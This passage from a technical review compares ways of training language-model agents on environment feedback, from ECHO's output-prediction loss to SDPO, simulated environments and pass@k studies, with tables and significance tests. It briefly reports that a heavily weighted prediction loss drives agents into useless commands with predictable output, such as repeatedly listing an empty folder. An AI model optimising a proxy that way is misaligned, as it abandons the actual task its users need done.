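| The traceback | No | Yes |
| A harness warning about a badly formed command | No | No |

The team left out the warnings because the model memorises their fixed wording within about 60 training steps and learns little from them after that. The second loss needs no extra attempts and very little extra computation, because training already computes a probability for every token in the record.

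The experiment compared ECHO with plain GRPO on 8,770 terminal tasks over 500 steps, with 16 attempts per task and up to 16 turns per attempt. GPT-5 had solved every task at least once in 16 attempts. The starting models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, and a version of the 8B model fine-tuned on GLM-4.6's demonstrations. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, first on 100 held-out tasks from the same collection and then on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

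| Starting model | Held-out, GRPO | Held-out, ECHO | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, GRPO | Terminal-Bench, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 63.5 | 73.1 | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |

With five attempts per task, each Terminal-Bench score rests on 445 attempts. ECHO raised the number of successes from 12 to 23 at 8B and from 23 to 48 at 14B. When training started from the demonstrations, successes rose from 34 to 35. Shrivastava and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.5 points for each score, which implies about 2.1 points for the difference between two independent scores. The 8B gain is only 1.2 times that difference's standard error and could be chance, while the 14B gain is 2.6 times as large as the error and probably isn't. Neither comparison accounts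 for variation between training runs. The held-out gains at 8B are more certain, at about nine points with an uncertainty of about 2.5 points on each score.

The result for the model first trained on demonstrations is hard to interpret. ECHO added almost ten points on the held-out tasks, but the gain didn't carry over to Terminal-Bench, where pass@3 fell slightly, from 14.38 to 13.82 per cent. The demonstrations may already have taught the model what prediction teaches, but that wouldn't explain the gain on the held-out tasks. Prediction may also have had less influence in this run, because the paper's appendix lists its weight as 0.02, although the main text gives 0.05 for all runs.

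ECHO also cut the share of Terminal-Bench attempts that ran out of time at 8B, from 19.8 to 9.0 per cent, but fewer timeouts can't explain all the results. When training started from a model already trained on demonstrations, timeouts fell from 45.2 to 24.7 per cent with almost no gain in success. At 14B, timeouts rose slightly while successes doubled.

To test whether the models had learned how terminals behave, the team measured their predictions on attempts by a different model, Qwen3-32B. On the held-out tasks, ECHO cut the 8B model's cross-entropy from 0.29 to 0.07, which means the geometric mean probability it gave to the correct next token rose from about 75 to 93 per cent. Cross-entropy fell less on two sets of less familiar tasks, from 0.46 to 0.32 on one and from 0.35 to 0.25 on the other. GRPO alone barely changed these figures.

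Yet GRPO alone had raised the same model's success on the held-out tasks from 34.2 to 54.9 per cent. An agent can therefore become much better at using a terminal without becoming better at predicting its output. Better prediction came with a further gain in success, but this doesn't prove that knowledge of terminals caused the gain. The extra loss might also help by making training more stable. Pairing each command with output from a different command would test this, since the model would still train on terminal text but could not learn what its commands do.

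Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how much of the gap between GRPO with and without demonstrations ECHO could close without using any. It closed all of the gap on the held-out tasks (101.6 per cent) and half of it on Terminal-Bench pass@1. The second figure rests on small numbers, since demonstrations added 22 successes to GRPO's 12 and ECHO added 11. Their explanation is that prediction teaches familiarity with the terminal, while demonstrations also teach strategy, such as which command to try first and when to stop.

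The weight on prediction has to stay small. The team tried seven values and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked. At 0.1, performance levelled off or declined. At 0.2, training could collapse into attempts whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. For example, an agent might keep listing an empty folder. L_Env scores only the output that follows a command, so it doesn't directly reward choosing commands with predictable output. The collapse presumably happens because the same model parameters predict output and choose commands, so training heavily on prediction also changes which commands the agent chooses.

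### Other ways to train on feedback

ECHO's agent still has a terminal when it is tested. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to train a model to give better first answers without feedback at test time. During training, Llama 3.1 8B answers, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, criticises the answer, and Llama then writes a second one.

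One of their methods, feedback modelling, adds a loss for predicting the critique, much as ECHO does for terminal output. The other, self-distillation, trains the model to produce its revised answer on the first attempt, without the critique. Each revised answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the first answers. If two of eight first answers are right and all eight revisions are right, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Standard GRPO would compare the revisions only with one another, so the model would learn nothing from them.

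Plain GRPO reached 37.3 per cent on first answers in Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying. GRPO with the critiques in context reached 35.2 per cent, self-distillation 80.2 and feedback modelling 88.0. The gains on competition mathematics were much smaller. On MATH500, plain GRPO reached 52.6 per cent and feedback modelling 56.7.

In most of these tasks, putting critiques in the context did little to improve the first answer, which fits the 8B model's results in *RLEF*. The Binary Matrix puzzle is a large exception, with GRPO reaching 95.0 per cent with critiques in context and 12.5 per cent without them. The critic also has almost thirty times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the gains may come from a stronger model's expert advice, which a terminal's output does not contain.

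Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the larger critic. Their method, SDPO, uses one model as both student and teacher. The student writes an answer and receives feedback, such as a runtime error. The trainer then puts the feedback in the prompt and computes how probable the same model now finds each token of its original answer. The advantage of a token is

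log (probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is to leave out n. This feedback mainly changes the probabilities of the few tokens that set the end of the range. If feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the token's advantage is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have an advantage near zero.

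On 131 competitive programming questions from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 for an improved version of GRPO. Training and scoring appear to use the same questions, and the training tests are a random half of the scoring tests. The scores therefore don't measure performance on new questions, though the comparison between methods is still fair. Another experiment tested the feedback without token-by-token credit by averaging SDPO's advantages over each answer. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the feedback itself was useful.

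SDPO can also learn before the first success, which GRPO can't. When applied to single questions that the base model had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving in 64 attempts, SDPO needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) moves prediction to a stage before reinforcement learning. Its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model trained on a large collection of actions and observations from Python interpreters and Docker containers. In ECHO, the model instead predicts responses to its own latest commands, so its training data changes as the agent improves. *CWM* presents its evidence that this earlier prediction training helps coding agents as first steps. Prediction's contribution can't be isolated from the final model's scores, because they combine the effects of several training stages. The model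 can simulate Python code step by step, and Qwen-AgentWorld takes the idea further by replacing the live environment with a model.

The terminal record can also help distribute the reward among actions without the model being trained to predict the record. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) uses the structure of shell commands to assign credit for the final result to individual actions. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) traces which files each command read and wrote and connects them to the files the verifier checks.

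In the failed attempt at the orders task, such a trace would link the script that the hidden test runs to both the faulty edit and the sensible decision, one turn earlier, to read that script. Tracing can show which steps affected the result, but not which one was wrong. A method that only divides up an outcome reward also has nothing to divide when every attempt fails, whereas per-test rewards, as in DELTA, can still differ between failed attempts.

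### When output is informative and when it is noise

In a further test, Shrivastava and colleagues removed the reward and trained their strongest 8B ECHO model for up to 100 more steps on L_Env alone. The agent kept acting, but training no longer used any information about whether its attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Attempts used for training | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the original collection | All | +3.8 |
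| PyTerm (writing Python scripts) | Only those with valid commands | +10.0 |
| Internal development set | Only those with valid commands | +5.2 |
| TBLite (varied shell tasks) | Only those with valid commands | −3.9 |

These are the best results reached on each set, which favors the method, but success on TBLite still fell. The test shows that prediction alone can sometimes improve an agent's actions, but not that an agent could learn from scratch without a verifier, because the model had already trained with one for 500 steps.

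On hard tasks, the agent often wrote malformed commands or got stuck in loops, so without the filter for valid commands it would learn to predict the results of its own mistakes. But the filter can't explain why the results on PyTerm and TBLite were so different, since the team applied it to both and the model began with similar success rates on them. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the output accounts for the difference. A Python script produces tracebacks and printed values that often indicate what to change next. TBLite tasks depend more on configuration and running processes that the terminal doesn't display, so the output is less relevant to the right next action. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets differ in many other ways.

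Other experiments support the idea that the content of the feedback matters. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with one sentence saying whether the answer was correct, self-distillation performed much worse. Hübotter and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback after 60 steps of training. SDPO reached 39.9 per cent with only the environment's output, 42.6 per cent with only a successful answer from the same group of attempts, and 48.3 per cent with both. The environment's output was less effective alone, but it added information that a successful answer didn't provide. It is also available before the model has solved a question.

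Feedback that helps one model can be noise to another. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO, presumably because the model struggled to work out its mistakes from the feedback. Gehring and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave their models results from many more tests at test time. The 70B model improved from 37.5 to 40.4 per cent on validation problems, while the 8B model gained about one point on validation problems but lost 1.6 points on test problems.

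Even a skilled agent can't tell from the output whether it is right if the output is the same either way. Both attempts at the orders task end with "1 passed", so learning to predict that line doesn't teach the model which edit was correct. SDPO's teacher would also have no reason to reject the faulty edit unless it received the successful attempt too, and the trainer can identify that attempt only from the hidden test.

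## Experiments that replace the live environment with something else

The agents in the ECHO experiments always had a working terminal during training, so those experiments couldn't show whether the agents needed one. Other teams have removed the live environment and trained models on final answers, on recordings of another agent's work, or in a simulation.

A live terminal's responses are true, because real software produces them, and they depend on the learner's own actions. These substitutes separate those two useful properties. The test run in the orders task shows the possible combinations.

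| Who ran the test | Real software responds | A language model makes up the response |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent | A recorded traceback from the teacher's attempt | An invented traceback in a synthetic demonstration |
| The learner | A live traceback from the learner's attempt | An invented traceback in reply to the learner's command |

A recording accurately shows how the environment responded, but only to commands the teacher ran. A simulation can respond to any command, though the response may be wrong.

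### Final answers without the steps

The most direct comparison is in *3DCodeFactory* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). A teacher model, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, wrote programs that build scenes in Blender (a 3D modelling program) or Three.js (a library for 3D graphics in web browsers). The teacher could run its code, look at the rendered images and revise, and it made about 414 tool calls per task on average. The team kept one good attempt at each of 5,045 tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on the whole trajectories, including the execution, inspection and editing. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on only the task descriptions and final programs.

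They tested the models on BlenderWorld, a benchmark of complex Blender scenes. Each scene's score is the mean of its completeness and refinement. Completeness is the weighted share of the task's requirements that the scene meets, and refinement is the average of ratings for qualities such as geometry and lighting.

| Training data | Completeness | Refinement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.70 | 48.34 | 53.02 |
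| Final programs only | 62.46 | 54.30 | 58.38 |
| Unfiltered trajectories | 74.27 | 53.45 | 63.86 |
| Filtered trajectories | 78.43 | 61.83 | 70.13 |

Training on the final programs gained 5.4 points, about 31 per cent of the 17.1 points gained by training on the filtered trajectories. But the two training sets differed in more than the presence of feedback. The team split long trajectories into segments and trained on them for 765 steps, with 48 sequences per step. At that batch size, the 5,045 single pairs in the final-program set fill only about 105 steps. The model trained on trajectories therefore received about seven times as many updates, and it also saw far more text per task.

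The model also learned to work for longer. Its median attempt grew from 85 turns to 160, and it first looked at a render 13 per cent of the way through an attempt instead of 31 per cent. Before training, it often stopped with the scene unfinished. A model can't learn from a final program when to inspect its work or when to stop, so some of the gain probably comes from better working habits. The two parts of the score fit this explanation. Training on unfiltered trajectories raised completeness by 16.6 points, compared with 4.8 for training on final programs, but it did no better on refinement.

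Learning these habits requires a record of the steps but may not require the content of the environment's responses. Training on the same actions with mismatched renders would test this. Wang and colleagues did not train the student to predict renders or error messages, so the responses could help only as context for predicting the teacher's next action.

The result still shows that a large improvement in agent performance doesn't require live responses to the learner's own actions, because the student gained 17 points without acting in Blender during training. A student trained on recordings can also reach situations its teacher never met. The team partly addressed this problem by excluding the teacher's faulty steps from the loss but keeping the steps in which the teacher diagnosed and repaired them. The student therefore learned how to recover from mistakes, though only from those its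 teacher made.

Multi-turn data doesn't always help. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on about 700 single-turn examples of tool use, and separately on about 700 multi-turn examples from the same sources. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, the model scored 22.7 per cent before this training, 20.2 per cent after single-turn training and 15.9 per cent after multi-turn training. Its single-turn scores barely changed in either case.

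Liu and colleagues suspect that the conversations were noisy, because an error in an early turn can spoil the turns that follow even if the data labels them correct. *3DCodeFactory* gives this explanation some support, since filtering its trajectories added 6.3 points. But training on the unfiltered trajectories still beat no training by 10.8 points, so noise doesn't always make multi-turn data harmful. The tool-calling result also comes from one training run per dataset, and its reported uncertainty of less than a point covers only repeated testing. In the same study, changing how the harness formatted the conversation history moved multi-turn scores by 6 to 8 points, about as much as the multi-turn training did. The team held that format fixed, but the effect shows that such scores are sensitive to the test setup.

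Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed live interaction from a different kind of data, multi-turn conversations about programming. Their method, AutoInteract, turns a programming task with tests into a conversation in which a simulated user clarifies the request, changes it or reports failures. A copy of the model saved before training writes the assistant's side. During reinforcement learning, the model receives this prewritten conversation and writes only the last reply, which the tests score. The user's messages are therefore plausible responses to the earlier copy's actions, and the simulated user never responds to what the model in training writes.

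In one version, the team ran the same pipeline but put each task into a single message. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on competitive programming problems, problems from the same pool that are spread over a conversation, and SWE-Together, a set of 109 repository tasks with a simulated user. The SWE-Together figure is the average of three measures of correctness.

| Training data | Single-turn problems | Problems in conversation | Repository tasks | Mean |
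|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 23.0 | 3.2 | 21.0 |
| AutoInteract | 42.8 | 43.2 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| AutoInteract, one message per task | 39.4 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 28.2 |

Removing the conversations lowers scores mostly on the conversational test, which the team built with the same interaction patterns as the training data. The average barely changes on the repository tasks, which are the closest of the three tests to work in a terminal. The conversations seem to have taught the model to assemble a specification that arrives in pieces, which is useful but different from learning what a command does to a file system.

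### Skills taught before agent training

If a model can learn most of its skills from single-turn tasks, it may need only a little practice as an agent. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, tested this idea on fixing bugs in software repositories. Their 72-billion-parameter model first learned to work in a fixed pipeline called Agentless, where one step finds the relevant file and another writes the edit. It also learned to write tests that reproduce a bug. Each step is a single-turn problem, so the model never runs a command and reads the result before its next edit.

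In this pipeline, Kimi-Dev solved 60.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. It generated 40 candidate patches and 40 candidate tests per issue, and the harness ran the tests to select a patch. With one patch and one test, it solved 48.0 per cent. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 public agent trajectories, after which it solved 48.6 per cent in single attempts as an interactive agent.

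SWE-bench Verified is less trusted now than it was then. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Yang and colleagues kept the benchmark's repositories out of their own additional training data, but the Qwen2.5 model they started from may already have been trained on them.

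The two single-attempt scores are nearly equal, so being able to run code and react to the results brought little visible benefit here. An agent with more training might have made better use of this ability. Yang and colleagues conclude more favourably that single-turn training teaches skills, such as locating faults and checking one's own work, that make later agent training efficient.

But Kimi-Dev did not learn entirely without an environment. Its reinforcement learning used tasks with executable environments, and a patch earned a reward only if it passed the real tests. Before that, the model trained on about 150 billion tokens. More than half of these came from synthetic data with reasoning and "agentic interaction patterns" (about 20 billion tokens, each appearing four times). The 5,000 trajectories then added recorded responses from real repositories. The study therefore supports the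 narrower claim that a model can learn much of bug fixing from the outcome of executed tests without receiving any output during an attempt.

A model can need very few recordings. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 78 recorded demonstrations of software development and research work. It scored 73.5 per cent on AgencyBench, a benchmark of long multi-step tasks, compared with 45.1 per cent for GLM-4.5. They also report a relative improvement of 53.7 per cent over models trained on 10,000 samples, and conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity.

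These demonstrations came from a real command-line environment, where people worked with a model and the software returned real output. They average 42,400 tokens each and total about 3.3 million. That is very little text for learning how software behaves, so the demonstrations more likely drew out skills the model already had. The comparison with 10,000 samples varies the source and quality of the data as well as its size, so it can't show which of these made the difference. *LIMI* is evidence that a model may need few recorded responses to become a better agent, but not that it needs none.

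### A model in place of the environment

A simulated environment, unlike a recording, can respond to the agent's own choices. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduced DreamGym, in which a language model reasons about the agent's action, the task and the history, and writes the next state. DreamGym also generates new tasks at a difficulty suited to the agent. The paper reports consistent gains, including when agents move from the simulation to real environments. It concludes that the main bottleneck is the quality and structure of the interaction data. If so, producing useful data matters more than copying the environment exactly.

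The most detailed evidence comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026). The team trained two simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments in seven domains, including terminals, software repositories and web search. It then trained agents inside the simulations and tested them on separate benchmarks.

For web search, the team compared training in a simulation with training on a live search engine. The simulation used 1,000 small invented worlds, each built around a database of fictional but consistent facts, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. Agents were tested on WideSearch, where they collect facts from the real web into a table. On the measure that scores individual cells, the starting model got 34.0. In the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in simulation reached 50.3 and the one trained on live search reached 45.6.

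This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of true responses, because the team also instructed the simulated search engine to leave the full answer out of its result summaries, which forced the agent to open pages. Page openings per attempt rose from 2.5 to 4.0 for the agent trained in simulation, but fell from 2.5 to 1.5 for the agent trained on live search, because real summaries often contained enough information. Opening more pages presumably helped on a test that rewards complete tables. A live search engine modified to return shorter summaries might have produced the same benefit.

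Even so, the result shows that an agent can learn how to search without receiving true facts. The agent learned to reformulate queries and combine sources by using pages about events that never happened. The simulators were also least accurate at search. A language model compared the larger simulator's output with real responses and scored it 37.8 out of 100 for search and 57.7 for terminals. The inaccuracy in search did little harm because a fictional world only has to be consistent with itself.

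A simulated terminal has less freedom. In the orders task, it would have to track that one amount is blank. Otherwise it might respond to the first test run with "1 passed", and the agent could learn that the broken script works. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports this kind of problem for agents that use software tools. On Tool Decathlon, a set of tasks spanning 32 applications, plain simulated training lowered the score from 32.4 to 31.5. Giving the simulator a summary of the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions, along with instructions for each turn, raised the score to 36.1. On MCPMark, another tool-use benchmark, plain simulated training raised the score from 21.5 to 24.6, and adding the summary and instructions raised it to 33.8.

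The team attributes the failure on Tool Decathlon to a lack of grounding. The controlled version also included deliberate obstacles, such as failed requests and incomplete results, so the gains may come partly from harder practice. Another comparison isolates the simulator's effect better. The team trained agents on simulated tasks for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent platform, and changed only the model that simulated the environment. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general language model, the score rose from 65.4 to 66.7 on one benchmark and fell from 47.9 to 47.8 on another. With the larger trained simulator, the scores reached 69.7 and 55.0. Responses that sound right were therefore not enough for the larger gains. The better simulator had learned from a huge collection of real environment responses, so training without a live environment still depended on records of how real environments behave.

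None of the simulated agents trained against a copy of a live terminal under matched conditions, so the result for search may not carry over to terminals. The closest evidence for terminals comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which trained the agent itself, a 35-billion-parameter model, to predict the environment's next response in recorded interactions, with no tool use. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, averaged over five runs, rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent. ECHO, which trained the learner to predict responses to its own commands, had recovered half of the benefit of demonstrations on the same benchmark. *Qwen-AgentWorld* did not include a comparison model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on an unrelated task, so prediction may not account for the whole gain.

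*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on invented terminal responses to another agent's actions. Its 9,464 synthetic demonstrations covered security competition tasks, with one language model playing the competitor and another playing the terminal. Tested with a real terminal on three benchmarks, Qwen3-32B improved from 22.0 to 33.4 per cent overall, so training on invented responses can teach skills that work on real systems. However, the model playing the terminal had a person's written solution to each task and could give hints, so human knowledge of the real system shaped its responses. The study had no recordings from real terminals for the same tasks, so it is unknown how much performance was lost by using invented responses.

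### Execution as a check on the training data

Most of these substitutions remove or weaken what Silver and Sutton call grounded observations, but keep some real check on the result. Kimi-Dev received no output during an attempt, but real tests determined its reward. *Cyber-Zero* ran nothing while generating data and kept a demonstration only if it ended with the correct answer from the written solution.

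AutoInteract's pipeline normally runs candidate solutions against tests to find tasks that are valid and suitably difficult. When Li and colleagues had a language model judge the solutions instead, the mean score fell from 34.0 to 25.0, a larger drop than removing the conversations caused. On single-turn problems, training on the resulting tasks lowered the model's score from 36.8 to 28.0. A language model judge can miss invalid problems, and training on them can make a model worse.

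No test could determine whether a scene in *3DCodeFactory* looked right, so a checking agent ran the finished scene, operated its controls and inspected it from several angles, and a language model then scored it. Three specialists independently reviewed 300 attempts. The automatic check caught 91 per cent of those they considered defective, and 87 per cent of its rejections were correct.

In the simulated OpenClaw tasks, a language model produced the environment's responses and generated rubrics supplied the reward, yet the agents improved on both benchmarks. So neither the responses nor the reward strictly has to come from real execution, at least when the simulator is good enough. The best-supported remaining claim is that accurate information has to enter somewhere, whether through the responses, the reward or the data that trained the simulator. A separate question is whether accurate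 responses to a learner's own actions add something that recordings can't, and testing that requires a matched comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

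## Measurements of which tasks become solvable after training

In the best-known measurements, which cover single-turn reasoning, training added almost nothing to the set of tasks that a model solves at least once in many attempts. Two studies of agents report that training did expand this set, although one of those results is based on a handful of problems.

### The sceptical result for single-turn reasoning

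*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) set out the sceptical case. It compared models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers with the same models before that training (the base models), on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

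Training even seemed to shrink the set of solvable problems. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. After training, more problems had success rates near 100 per cent, but more also had a rate of zero. GRPO strengthens whichever successful answers it happens to sample, so the model can lose rare routes to a solution.

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where luck is an unlikely explanation because an answer must pass a set of tests. To check whether the trained models had merely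 become less varied, they raised the sampling temperature until the outputs were as random as the base model's. This helped slightly but did not close the gap.

The method can detect an expansion in what a model can solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved clearly more problems than its base model at both small and large k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher model can supply new reasoning patterns, while the reinforcement learning of the time only made existing patterns more frequent.

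The paper by Yue and colleagues, a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, became the usual starting point for this debate. Its result covers models of up to 32 billion parameters and the training recipes of early 2025, and it left open whether much longer training would change the outcome. Some later results differed. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pre-training checkpoints and raised success at large k as well as at k = 1. Yue and colleagues also suggested an explanation that is directly relevant to terminals: their models may have lacked the means to generate new experience because they never interacted with an environment over several turns.

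### Limiting turns as well as attempts

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced pass@(k,T) to test agents. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most T turns. The estimator is the same as for pass@k. With T = 0, the agent must answer from memory, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k.

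Their example of why T matters is a question about the nationality of a film's director. An agent with two searches can look up the film, read the director's name and then look up the director. An agent with one search finds the name but must answer without looking up the director. Another attempt doesn't help, because it starts without the name found in the previous one. The agent could guess the name and search for it directly, but if it has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing right, it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts.

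Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions each draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. Half were dependent questions, in which the second search depends on the first, as in the film example. The other half required comparing two things named in the question. The agent had one tool, which searched ten paragraphs and returned the best match. One copy of the model was trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, and another by supervised fine-tuning on one demonstration per question for the same 200 questions. The table shows how many dependent questions, out of 100 in the test set, each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

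| Searches allowed | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

With five searches, the GRPO-trained model solved five questions that the base model had never solved and failed one that the base model had solved. Compared with the SFT model, it gained nine questions and lost one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do, but only on tasks in which each search builds on the last.

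The rest of the table makes the second conclusion doubtful. The base model solved 67 of the 100 questions with a single search, so most of them did not need a second. A model that already knows something about the director may be able to answer once it has the name, and with only ten paragraphs to search, one query may find the second paragraph directly. The trained agent's lead also does not depend on chaining searches, since it was six questions with no search, four with one, two or five searches, and two with three.

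Zhai and colleagues, however, inspected the five newly solved questions and found evidence of better chaining of searches. In all five, the base model found the right first paragraph but failed to use it. It rephrased the first question, wrote a query so specific that it missed the second paragraph, or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent copied the right name into its next search.

### What six changed questions can show

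A sign test shows how much weight the five-to-one split can bear. If training made no difference, each question that changed hands would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.22

so chance alone would produce such a result in more than a fifth of experiments. With only six changed questions, nothing short of six to nil would have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. For the comparison with SFT, the figure is

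2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 22/1,024 ≈ 0.02

which is fairly strong. The questions that compare two named things also split five to one in favour of GRPO over the base model. Pooling both types gives ten gains and two losses, with a probability of about 0.04, but Zhai and colleagues had predicted a difference between the types, so pooling them abandons the claim about dependent searches.

Repeating the 64 attempts could change the counts too. A model whose true success rate on a question is one in 64 will fail all 64 attempts 37 per cent of the time. Zhai and colleagues tried to allow for this by simulating repeats from the observed success rates. The simulated gains over the base model ranged from two to eight questions and the losses from one to five, so the ranges overlap. The simulation also leaves out variation between training runs, and there was only one run. If training had stopped at step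 850 instead of step 1,000, the agent would have solved 78 dependent questions, one more than the base model.

Failing all 64 allowed attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a question will fail all 64 attempts in 53 per cent of cases. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6 per cent. Qu makes the general point that finite sampling can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. The success rate on the five questions may have risen from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, which would be an ordinary gain in reliability that was large enough for 64 attempts to detect.

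On dependent questions, training lowered the success rate for single attempts from 36.3 to 33.5 per cent, even though GRPO rewards single-attempt success. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as a trade of reliability for wider capability. Chen and colleagues had found the same combination in Codex merely by sampling at a higher temperature, which lowered pass@1 and raised pass@100. The trained agent did vary its searches more, averaging 45.5 different query sequences per question, compared with 40.1 before training. Zhai and colleagues sampled at only one temperature and name a temperature sweep among the most important next tests. If the base model also solved the same four questions at a higher temperature, training would not be needed to explain the gain.

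The comparison with SFT is better evidence that the two methods have different effects, and it partly answers whether an agent gains something from its own attempts that recordings don't provide. The SFT model lost seven dependent questions that the base model could solve and gained three. Its searches became much more uniform, with only 14.7 different sequences per question. The two methods shared the same 200 questions, but they weren't fully matched. GRPO produced 16,000 attempts over about 55 hours, while SFT trained on 200 demonstrations for about 12 minutes. A program also wrote those demonstrations from a template, using HotPotQA's answer key, so the "expert" searched for the exact titles of the right paragraphs. It relied on information that the demonstrations don't show, which is the situation that leads to the delusions Ortega and colleagues described. Varied demonstrations from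 a capable teacher might have worked better.

The base model and the GRPO agent each solved 84 of the 100 mathematics problems that the study also included, without any tool. The agent had not trained on mathematics, so this comparison tests transfer, although Zhai and colleagues treat it as a replication of the sceptical result.

### Longer tasks and recovery from errors

In a later, broader study, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in several environments that allow many more turns. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, receives test results and revises the program. The others are BFCL, where it calls software tools, and InterCode-SQL, where it queries databases.

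In all four, the trained models solved more tasks than their base models at every number of attempts up to 128. The curves didn't cross, unlike those Yue and colleagues measured. The same held for PPO, for a variant of GRPO that also assigns credit to individual steps, for two models from other families, and for Terminal-Bench 1.0, an earlier version of the benchmark whose scores are not comparable with those on 2.0.

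The closest comparison with the sceptical result comes from programming. Yue and colleagues tested DeepCoder-14B, a model trained to write whole programs in one go, and found that its base model matched it at large k. Zhu and colleagues built DeepCoder-MT from the same project's problems but let the model revise its programs after feedback, and the trained model stayed ahead of its base model. The models, tests and training also differed, so feedback may not explain the different results. Training one model on the same problems with and without feedback, then sampling both versions hundreds of times, would settle much of the question.

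The advantage depended on having enough turns. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the turn limit and with the full limit. "Mixed" refers to BudgetMix, a version of the training in which the turn limit varied from task to task.

| Environment (full limit) | Quarter: base | Quarter: GRPO | Quarter: mixed | Full: base | Full: GRPO | Full: mixed |
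|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

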